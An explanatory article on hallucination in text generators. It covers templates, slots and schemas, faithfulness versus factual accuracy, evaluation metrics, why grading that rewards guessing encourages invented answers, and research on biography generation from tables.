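# Hallucination in text generators and what templates and slots do to accuracy and fluency

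## How text generators work and what templates and slots restrict

A text generator is a computer program that produces sentences in a human language. Some generators answer questions or summarise documents. Others write prose from structured records such as tables and database entries. This is called data-to-text generation, and it is usually used to write weather forecasts, sports reports and financial summaries. Early generators followed hand-written rules. Most of today's are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. They write more naturally than rule-based generators, but they also hallucinate, which means they produce plausible statements that are false or that their input does not support. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) apply the word especially to cases where a model invents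 people or facts.

One remedy for hallucination is to limit what a text generator can write. A template is fixed wording with gaps, called slots, that each take one value. Other limits fix only the form of the output and leave the content open, as a questionnaire does. Whether such limits keep out false statements depends on which part of the system supplies the values.

### One token at a time

A language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The loop continues until the model produces a special token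 that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less probable token instead of the most probable one.

The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a whole sentence it is P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two), and so on.

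No step in this arithmetic checks whether the sentence is true. The probabilities come from training, in which the network learned which words tend to follow which. This often produces the right answer. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is very probable, followed by "Darwin", because the training text contains that answer many times. If the question is about the cuisine of a small restaurant that hardly appears in the training text, the same procedure produces one that sounds right for the restaurant's name. Training also tends to favour a guess over a blank. Jurafsky and Martin note that the probabilities models assign do not match how often the models are right, so a low probability is not a dependable warning of an error.

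Putting the facts into the prompt helps a great deal, because the words of the record then make matching words more probable, but the model can still make mistakes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) list several ways this happens in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. The model can draw on the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar entities. It can favour what it learned in training over what is in the prompt. It can also write a wrong token, which then becomes part of the text it uses to predict all the later ones.

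Newer models make fewer such errors, but they still make some. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on structured data from five domains, with one text to write about each item. The model averaged 0.12 errors per text on short descriptions of encyclopedia entries, 0.76 on weather forecasts and 1.05 on descriptions of mobile phones.

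### Faithful to the record, true of the world

An error can mean two things here. This invented entry from a restaurant database illustrates the difference: name, Alder House; food, Italian; price, moderate; rating, 3 out of 5.

| Generated sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alder House serves Italian food at moderate prices and has a rating of 3 out of 5. | Faithful |
| Alder House is a family-run restaurant that serves Italian food at moderate prices and has a rating of 3 out of 5. | Unsupported addition: "family-run" |
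| Alder House serves Italian food at high prices and has a rating of 3 out of 5. | Changed value: "high" for "moderate" |
| Alder House serves Italian food at moderate prices. | Omission, if the text should give the rating |
| Alder House serves Italian food at moderate prices and has a rating of 3 out of 5. (The kitchen switched to Thai food last month and nobody updated the database.) | Faithful and false |

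Text is faithful if it agrees with the input, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. The text in the last row is faithful but inaccurate. Text can also be accurate but unfaithful, as it would be if a model wrote "Thai" because its training data included a recent review.

Ji and colleagues call a changed value an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source, and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example is a hotel record with a name and a moderate price range. "High price range" contradicts the record, and "in San Diego" adds a location the record doesn't give. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true and even useful to the reader, but most researchers treat it with suspicion because nobody can check it against the data.

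Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Ji and colleagues' survey uses *factuality* to mean agreement with the world, but cites other work that uses it to mean agreement with the input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, much as above. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists inconsistent definitions among the main obstacles to comparing tests. The distinction matters for templates and slots because they can make a text agree with its record but can't correct errors in the record.

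### Restrictions from tightest to loosest

The tightest restriction is a template that a person writes and code fills. *Real vs. template-based natural language generation*, a paper from the early 2000s by Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, gives the example "[train] is leaving [town] now", where the program looks up the train and the town in a table. (A template with no slots is called canned text.) Good templates also have conditions for when they can be used. The train template is usable only close to the departure time, and the system needs others for trains that have already left or will leave later. In GoalGetter, a system that wrote Dutch football reports, one template for a goal applied only if the report had already given the result, the goal was the next one to report, and it was not an own goal. Without the last condition, the program could have filled every slot correctly and still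 described an own goal as a goal for the scorer's team.

A rule-based program composes the sentence as well as filling it in. Its input is often a set of triples, which are single facts in the form (subject, relation, object). It can turn (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) into "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes typical programs of this kind as grouping the triples by subject, turning each group into a clause and then polishing the clause into a sentence. The border between these programs and templates is not sharp. Van Deemter and colleagues point out that GoalGetter's slot for a player called a function that could return "Kluivert", "the striker" or "he", depending on what the report had already mentioned.

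Some systems use a language model that chooses the wording but writes a field name, or slot, wherever a value belongs, as in "If you like [FOOD] food, try [NAME]". Code then replaces each slot with the value from the record. Developers train such a model on example texts in which they have replaced the values with slot names, a step called delexicalisation, so that it learns the phrasing without the facts.

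A schema restricts the form of an output by formally specifying its fields, types and permitted values, usually in JSON, a plain-text data format. Software can enforce the schema during generation through constrained decoding. At each step, it blocks every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, where they had language models list errors. Each entry had to contain a reason, the faulty words and a number for the type of error.

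Some of the researchers' models did not support enforcing an output format, so the researchers kept the last piece of valid JSON in each raw answer. Requesting a format in the prompt is the loosest restriction. It makes the right format more likely but does not prevent the model from producing anything else.

### Who fills the slot

Here is the Alder House record under two of these restrictions. First a template, with the text that code makes from it:

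> [name] serves [food] food at [price] prices. Its rating is [rating] out of 5.
>
> Alder House serves Italian food at moderate prices. Its rating is 3 out of 5.

Now a schema with four fields. The name and the food may be any text, the price must be "low", "moderate" or "high", and the rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5. A language model reads the record and could produce this:

> {"name": "Alder House", "food": "Italian", "price": "high", "rating": 3}

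The output satisfies the schema, but the price is wrong. Constrained decoding would have stopped the model from writing "pricey", which is not on the list of allowed values, but it would have let "high" through because that value is on the list.

With templates, rule-based programs and placeholders, code copies each value from the record into the text, so only a bug can change it. With enforced schemas and requested formats, the model fills the slot from the prompt or from what it remembers of its training. It predicts the value as it predicts any other text, so the value can be wrong in the same ways. A placeholder therefore protects the value and a schema does not, although the schema looks much stricter because it controls every bracket and field name, while a model can word the sentence around a placeholder as it likes.

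Code still gives only a narrow guarantee. The announcement "[train] is leaving [town] now" can have the right train and town but come an hour late. A model that writes placeholders can pick the wrong field, or skip the placeholder and call a restaurant "cheap" in its own words. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, credit traditional systems built on rules and templates with built-in faithfulness to the input, a controlled style and quick responses. But people must write new templates for each kind of response, templates from one domain may not suit another, and a limited stock of them makes the text less natural.

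### How researchers measure accuracy and fluency

The most direct method is to have people compare each text with its data. Lango and Dušek had six specialists check 300 texts, which three systems had generated from the same 100 inputs. The specialists answered yes or no to whether each text contained a major hallucination (a fact that the data did not support), a minor one (such as a misspelt name), an omission, or a repetition. They also judged fluency by noting bad grammar and passages that were hard to read. Other studies ask for ratings on a scale. Checking is slow because a wrong figure looks just like a right one. Reiter (2021) gives the example of a player who "scored 8 points" in the report but 12 in the game. That article, *Why neural language models don't work well in NLG*, was written for the blog of a company that sells data-to-text software.

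To save money, researchers long relied on word-overlap scores. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes what share of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference text. ROUGE, common in work on summaries, also counts how much of the reference reappears. Suppose the reference is "Alder House serves Italian food at moderate prices." The false sentence "Alder House serves Italian food at high prices" matches it in seven of eight words and five of seven word pairs. The accurate sentence "You can eat Italian at Alder House for a moderate price" scores much lower, matching in only five of eleven words and one of ten pairs.

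*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes the same weakness in general terms, noting that a small change can make a text false while leaving its overlap high. Later scores compare meanings rather than spellings, which helps with synonyms but not much with facts. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced one of them, reports that the score has difficulty detecting factual errors. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, warns that incorrect content can receive high scores of either kind.

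Lango and Dušek's results for two language models show how far BLEU scores can mislead. BART, a small model they had trained on human-written examples of the task, scored clearly better than Llama 3.3, a much larger model that worked from a prompt alone (0.435 against 0.362). But the specialists found major hallucinations in 40% of BART's texts and 5% of Llama's. They saw almost no difference in fluency, with disfluencies in 20% and 22% respectively.

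Many recent studies check texts with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compare each text with its data, mark the faulty words and label them as incorrect, impossible to check, misleading or otherwise wrong. The error rates for GPT-4.1 above come from this judge. Human annotators checked 240 of the texts, and their ranking of the systems closely matched the judge's (a correlation above 0.90).

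An LLM judge's verdict on a single sentence deserves less trust than its average over many texts. Kasner and colleagues inspected a sample of the errors that several language models had marked in generated texts and propaganda articles, and accepted 49.5% of the marks as fully correct. They accepted 45.3% of the marks made by paid human annotators, who had passed a qualifying test and worked only on the generated texts. An LLM judge is therefore about as good as the annotators it replaces, and one of the models cost $3.60 per thousand texts, compared with roughly $500 for the annotators. But neither is good enough to settle whether a particular sentence is false.

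Error marking also misses omissions, since a missing fact leaves no words to mark. A generator could therefore improve its score by writing less. To check for this, Song and colleagues had two judges score how much of the data each text covered. The small models they had trained on a larger model's texts made the fewest errors for their size and also covered more of the data than the other small models.

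## Why a language model invents a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked for a day and a month, and only if the model knew the answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

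The prompt was in effect a form with one slot. Every answer fitted the slot, but the model had no record to take the date from. When ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were also asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search, each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year.

Kalai and colleagues trace such inventions to two causes. A model that closely matches the statistics of its training text will get some facts wrong, even if that text contains no errors. The tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

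### From writing statements to judging them

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, producing a base model. In post-training, developers train this model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The argument about training statistics covers only base models.

False statements in the training text cause some of the false statements in the output. To show that they are not the only cause, Kalai and colleagues assume a training text without any errors. Their proof links writing to an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are true statements sampled from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting an answer as valid if the model gives it a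 probability above 1/w, where w is the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the cut-off is 1/364.

The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

> err ≥ 2m − v/w − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model's answer is false | 364/365 |
| m | Share of the Is-It-Valid test that the rule gets wrong | 1/2 |
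| v | Number of valid answers (the largest number for any question) | 1 |
| w | Number of wrong answers (the smallest number for any question) | 364 |
| δ | Difference between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution | 0 |

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

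The factor of 2 holds for both mistakes the rule can make. If the rule accepts a false date, the model writes that date with probability above 1/w, more than twice the date's 1/(2w) share of the test. If the rule rejects a true date, the model has given that date too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other answers. As long as δ is small, it goes to answers that are also below the cut-off, nearly all of which are false.

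The term δ is a rough measure of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster meets a similar standard if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the answers above the cut-off had too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and training makes improvements of that kind. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training can undo this calibration, which may partly explain the poor match between probability and accuracy that Jurafsky and Martin describe.

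### Facts that appear once in the training text

The error rate for birthdays depends on how many of them are missing from the training text. Nobody can count those directly, but the facts that appear exactly once give an estimate. This method comes from Alan Turing, and Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applied it to language models. For example, a text might contain ten statements about birthdays, of which six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of two people who appear nowhere else. Two of the ten statements are single mentions, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next statement about a birthday will be about somebody new.

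Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. Their version of the result rests on several assumptions. Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. The training text has no errors, and the questions that people ask come from the same distribution as those in training. For a model trained on N examples, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

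> err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the 2 stands for the two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in the sample of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For ten thousand examples it is negative, so it is useless. With enough data, the bound comes close to the singleton rate, so if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

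The errors the rule predicts concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training. Birthdays mentioned only once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. To show how tight the bound is, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every date it has seen, even once. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. A real model may also fail to retain a date it saw once, which would add errors.

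A better network can't infer the missing dates, because nothing in the training text depends on them. Counting letters, however, follows a rule that a better model can apply. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and Vempala likewise found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about systematic facts such as sums.

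### Avoiding the errors by abstaining

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model could answer "I don't know" to every question about a birthday, even though the training distribution always gives a date. All of the model's probability is then on an answer that the training distribution never gives, so δ is 1. There are now two valid answers, and the bound becomes 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 1, which is just below zero, so the model can have no errors. But it no longer imitates its training text well, which is what pretraining rewards.

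Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to anything else. Like a template program, it copies its answers from a record, and it can answer very little.

Tests of real models show that abstaining can reduce hallucination but leaves more questions unanswered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on questions about entities from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities. But Llama declined about 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma declined about 3% and hallucinated on 58.7%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which makes a model much less useful.

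### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

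The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an unhelpful reply, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score less than a partly invented answer.

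Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The instructions would give a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score from answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for a guess is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. The table gives the average score for several levels of confidence.

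| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

Even a randomly guessed birthday earns a positive score on average when wrong answers aren't penalized. The grading method also affects how models compare. On the *KGHaluBench* questions, Llama and Gemma would tie at 38.8 points out of 100 under right-or-wrong grading. With a penalty of one point per false answer, Llama would score 8.8 and Gemma −19.9.

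Several national exams already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it, and they want the penalties in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that developers can ignore. This half of their argument is less secure than the proof, because they show that guessing raises scores on popular tests but report no experiment in which changing the grading made a model hallucinate less.

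### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model can abstain at the right moment only if its internal activity differs between names it has facts about and names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a difference with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into many separate patterns. They found some patterns that were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for unfamiliar athletes or films.

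The researchers then found that changing the strength of these patterns could make a chat model invent facts about unknown names instead of declining to answer, or decline questions about known ones. The patterns for unknown names also disrupted the part of the network that normally carries facts about a name forward to the point where the answer begins. The researchers had found the patterns in the base model, so post-training probably put an existing signal to a new use.

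Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where patterns that lead to a refusal are active by default and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers switched on the patterns for known names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

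The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When the researchers asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the patterns for known names were weakly active and held back the refusal. Once the model began to answer, it had to produce a title, and a famous one from the right field was plausible. When the researchers suppressed those patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The same thing may have happened with Kalai's birthday, since Kalai has published a lot, but that is a guess.

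These experiments reveal only part of the mechanism. The Anthropic researchers had to change the patterns far beyond their natural strength to get interesting effects, and activating the patterns for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. A model can also recognize a name and still have incorrect information about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an undated forum post, describes a similar experiment on a small Google model that confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic. Changing the patterns affected this false answer too, which suggests that they track whether the model has stored an answer, regardless of whether it is true.

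### How often current models invent answers

The closest large-scale equivalent of the birthday test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to test what models can recall without search tools or a supplied source (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and the answers come from authoritative sources. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

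Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, not 5%.

On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly. Carbon had the highest net score, with 54 compared with Fable's 46. The net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for incorrect ones and counts abstentions as zero.

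If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as its description implies, Fable answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which would make its hallucination rate nearly 70%. Carbon would have answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable therefore leads under right-or-wrong grading but falls behind Carbon when each error loses a point, as Kalai and colleagues would predict for a model that guesses more.

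Net scores have risen a lot in a year. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this lowered most scores, so it cannot explain the rise. The lowest hallucination rate is a less reliable sign of progress, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In a snapshot from around April 2026, the company listed Grok 4.20 as the lowest, with 17%. A couple of months later it listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with 1%.

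Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate, one more guess would raise the combined score only if its chance of being right were above about 59%. A prominent ranking has thus adopted part of the proposed remedy, although these weights cover only 15% of the index.

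*HalluHard* (February 2026) contains 950 conversations of several turns each about law, research, medicine and coding, in which an early mistake can carry over into later answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails a check or if the source does not support its content. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. These figures can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and handle abstentions differently.

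### Objections and replies

The proof covers base models, but most people use models that have been through post-training. Post-training can make δ large, so the bound alone can't explain why a chatbot invents a birthday. That explanation rests mainly on the argument about grading, which has weaker support. Some recent models have low error rates, which fits the view that developers can reduce these hallucinations without first supplying every missing fact.

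Another difficulty is what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's original framework does not define truth by meaning. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid and false ones from the start. It unrealistically assumes error-free training text, but Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text should only raise the error rate, so a lower bound would still hold.

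Web search can supply the missing date, and the results for Opus 4.5 indicate that it helps. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and a model can misstate facts even when they are in the text it is given.

Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. A model could answer "sometime in autumn", which in Kalai's case would be true and perhaps useful. Being off by a day may also matter less than being off by six months. Kalai and colleagues accept this and defend their scheme as a practical improvement on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

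A model that declines to answer can still invent things. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, so the right response is to decline. The paper examines 64 responses in which a model declined. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 included something false or non-existent.

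## Biographies written from tables and the facts they add

The model that invented Adam Kalai's birthday had no record to take it from, but a generator that has a record can still add a birth date the record lacks. This happens partly because the texts it learned from also contain facts missing from their records. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced the best-known collection of such texts, WikiBio, which covers 728,321 people with articles in the English Wikipedia. Each entry pairs the article's first sentence with its infobox, the table of basic facts beside the article, and a network learns to write the sentence from the table. However, the sentences were not written from the tables, and on average only about a third of the words in a sentence also occur in its table.

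### What one pair teaches

The infobox for the cyclist Kian Emadi gives his name, full name, discipline (track), role (rider), type (sprinter), professional years and teams. The sentence paired with it reads "Kian Emadi (born 29 July 1992) is a British track cyclist."

| Part of the sentence | Support in the table |
|---|---|
| Kian Emadi | The name field |
| born 29 July 1992 | None |
| British | None |
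| track cyclist | The discipline, "track", and a team called Sky Track Cycling |

When a word in the training biography, such as "track", also appears in the table, the network learns to copy it. When the biography gives a birth date that the table lacks, the network learns only that a date in brackets and a nationality usually follow a name. Given a new table without a birth date, it may well add a plausible date in brackets anyway.

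The table for the artist Duncan Eagleson contains only his name, nationality and occupations, but one network trained on WikiBio wrote that he was "born 1975".

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, took a sample of WikiBio tables paired with human-written sentences and had three people check each pair. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that the table did not support. The checkers agreed only moderately, because it isn't always clear what a reader can reasonably infer from a table.

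### Labelling the unsupported words

Discarding every mismatched pair would remove most of the collection. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) kept the pairs and labelled individual words instead. Their work predates today's large language models, but it shows how much of the problem comes from the training texts.

Their program first scores the nouns, names, adjectives and numbers in each human sentence. A word that appears in the table scores 1. Any other word gets a score based on how often it occurs alongside one of the table's entries in the whole collection:

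> score = ((c − m) / (M − m))²

Here c is the number of times the word and the entry occur together, M is the highest such count for any word with that entry, and m is the minimum count, 5, below which the score is zero. If M is 105, a word with a count of 55 scores (50/100)², or 0.25. A word such as "cyclist" can therefore count as supported even when the table contains only related terms. The program then averages the scores within each phrase that expresses one idea, and labels the phrase unsupported if the average is 0.4 or less.

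The network that learns from these labels has three decoders, the part of a network that produces the words. One is for content, one for hallucination and one for fluency. At every word, the network combines their internal states in a weighted sum. During training, the weights depend on the label:

| | Content | Hallucination | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a supported word | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
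| Training on an unsupported word | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing new sentences | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The sentence "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director" gives a nationality that is not in the table, so the hallucination decoder handles "Italian" and the content decoder handles the supported words around it. The fluency decoder works on every word, so it still learns from whole sentences. When the network writes new sentences, the user turns the hallucination decoder down. With it turned off, the output was slightly more precise but covered less of the table.

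Rebuffel and colleagues compared this network with several others, including an ordinary network trained on data from which they had deleted every word labelled as unsupported. Sixteen people also judged the human-written sentences and the output of three systems for 300 tables.

| Text | Words labelled as unsupported | BLEU | Average length in words | Fully factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Table entries covered |
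|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentences | 23.82% | – | 19.2 | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 |
| System with the best BLEU | 10.10% | 45.14 | 16.8 | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| Ordinary network | 4.20% | 41.77 | 13.8 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary network, filtered data | 0.74% | 34.66 | 12.0 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |
| Three-decoder network | 1.43% | 41.56 | 14.6 | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |

Filtering produced the fewest false additions, but its sentences were shorter and less fluent, and they left out more of the table. Deleting words from the training sentences had left many of them broken, and the network learned to write broken sentences too. Its entire output about one gymnast was "Polina Miller (born November 23, 1988) is a." The three-decoder network avoided this problem, and its sentences were rated slightly more fluent than the human ones, which had some misplaced punctuation from the way the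 collection was prepared.

The figures for unsupported words come from the researchers' own labels, which were also used to train the three-decoder network. The labels caught only about 60% of the words that people marked as hallucinated. Although the network's rate of unsupported words was 1.43%, human judges found something unsupported in nearly a quarter of its sentences. The judges did confirm that it hallucinated much less than the system with the best BLEU score, and that filtering reduced hallucination further.

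### Clean training sentences

If mismatched texts were the only cause, a network trained on clean ones should stop adding facts. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provided a way to test this, with about 120,000 examples from Wikipedia tables of all kinds. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported a sentence, deleted every phrase the table did not support, replaced unclear pronouns with names and corrected the grammar. One original sentence included the detail that an athlete had won a German under-23 title before being selected for the 1995 World Championships. The cleaned version is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

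The networks still hallucinated. Human judges found 76.2% of the best network's sentences faithful, compared with 93.6% of the human-written ones. One table recorded that the Western Province rugby team lost the 1939 Currie Cup to Transvaal by 17–6. The network gave the right teams and score but wrote that Western Province won. Parikh and colleagues concluded that faithfulness remains difficult for networks even when their training sentences are faithful. They did not compare the networks with a template program, because templates would be hard to design for tables with no common set of fields.

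Cleaning the training sentences still matters, however. Rebuffel and colleagues also trained their systems on the original ToTTo sentences, which match the highlighted cells even less closely than WikiBio's sentences match their tables. Filtering reduced fluency far more than it had on WikiBio, leaving only 29.4% of the output at least mostly fluent, compared with 91.2% for the three-decoder network. But only 55.9% of that network's sentences were fully factual.

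A sentence can also need a fact that the system never receives. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 82 relied on the title of the Wikipedia page, which often names the person the table is about. One highlighted row gives a year, the film *Pizza Bagel* and the role of Tommy. Without the page title, the network named the actor as "Harris". Adding the title was enough to correct the name to Pillarella.

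### High overlap scores beside factual errors

As with the Alder House sentences, word-overlap scores can rank a false text above an accurate one. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of Michael Dahlquist, whose Wikipedia sentence calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but whose table doesn't mention the band. They wrote three possible outputs, all with his correct name and dates, and scored them.

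| Ending of the sentence | Supported by the table? | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | No, and false | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first. PARENT, a score proposed by Dhingra and colleagues, compares the output with the table as well as with the human sentence. It gives credit for words that either one supports, and it does not penalise a system for leaving out facts that only the human sentence contains. Across a range of systems, PARENT correlated much better with human preferences than BLEU did (0.84 on average, against 0.48).

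Those preferences also show that the human sentences are poor examples to follow for this task. The judges considered naturalness, faithfulness and how much important information a sentence contained, and they had to count any added information against it, even if true. They preferred the best neural system to the human sentences and ranked a template program below both.

The same conflict between overlap and accuracy appears in newer models that learn from examples in the prompt. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA on ToTTo. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its BLEU score rose from 11.3 with no examples in the prompt to 22.0 with five, but the average probability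 that the table supported the sentence, as estimated by a separate model, fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Further training on ToTTo raised the best BLEU score to 24.2, but the estimated support was only 0.36.

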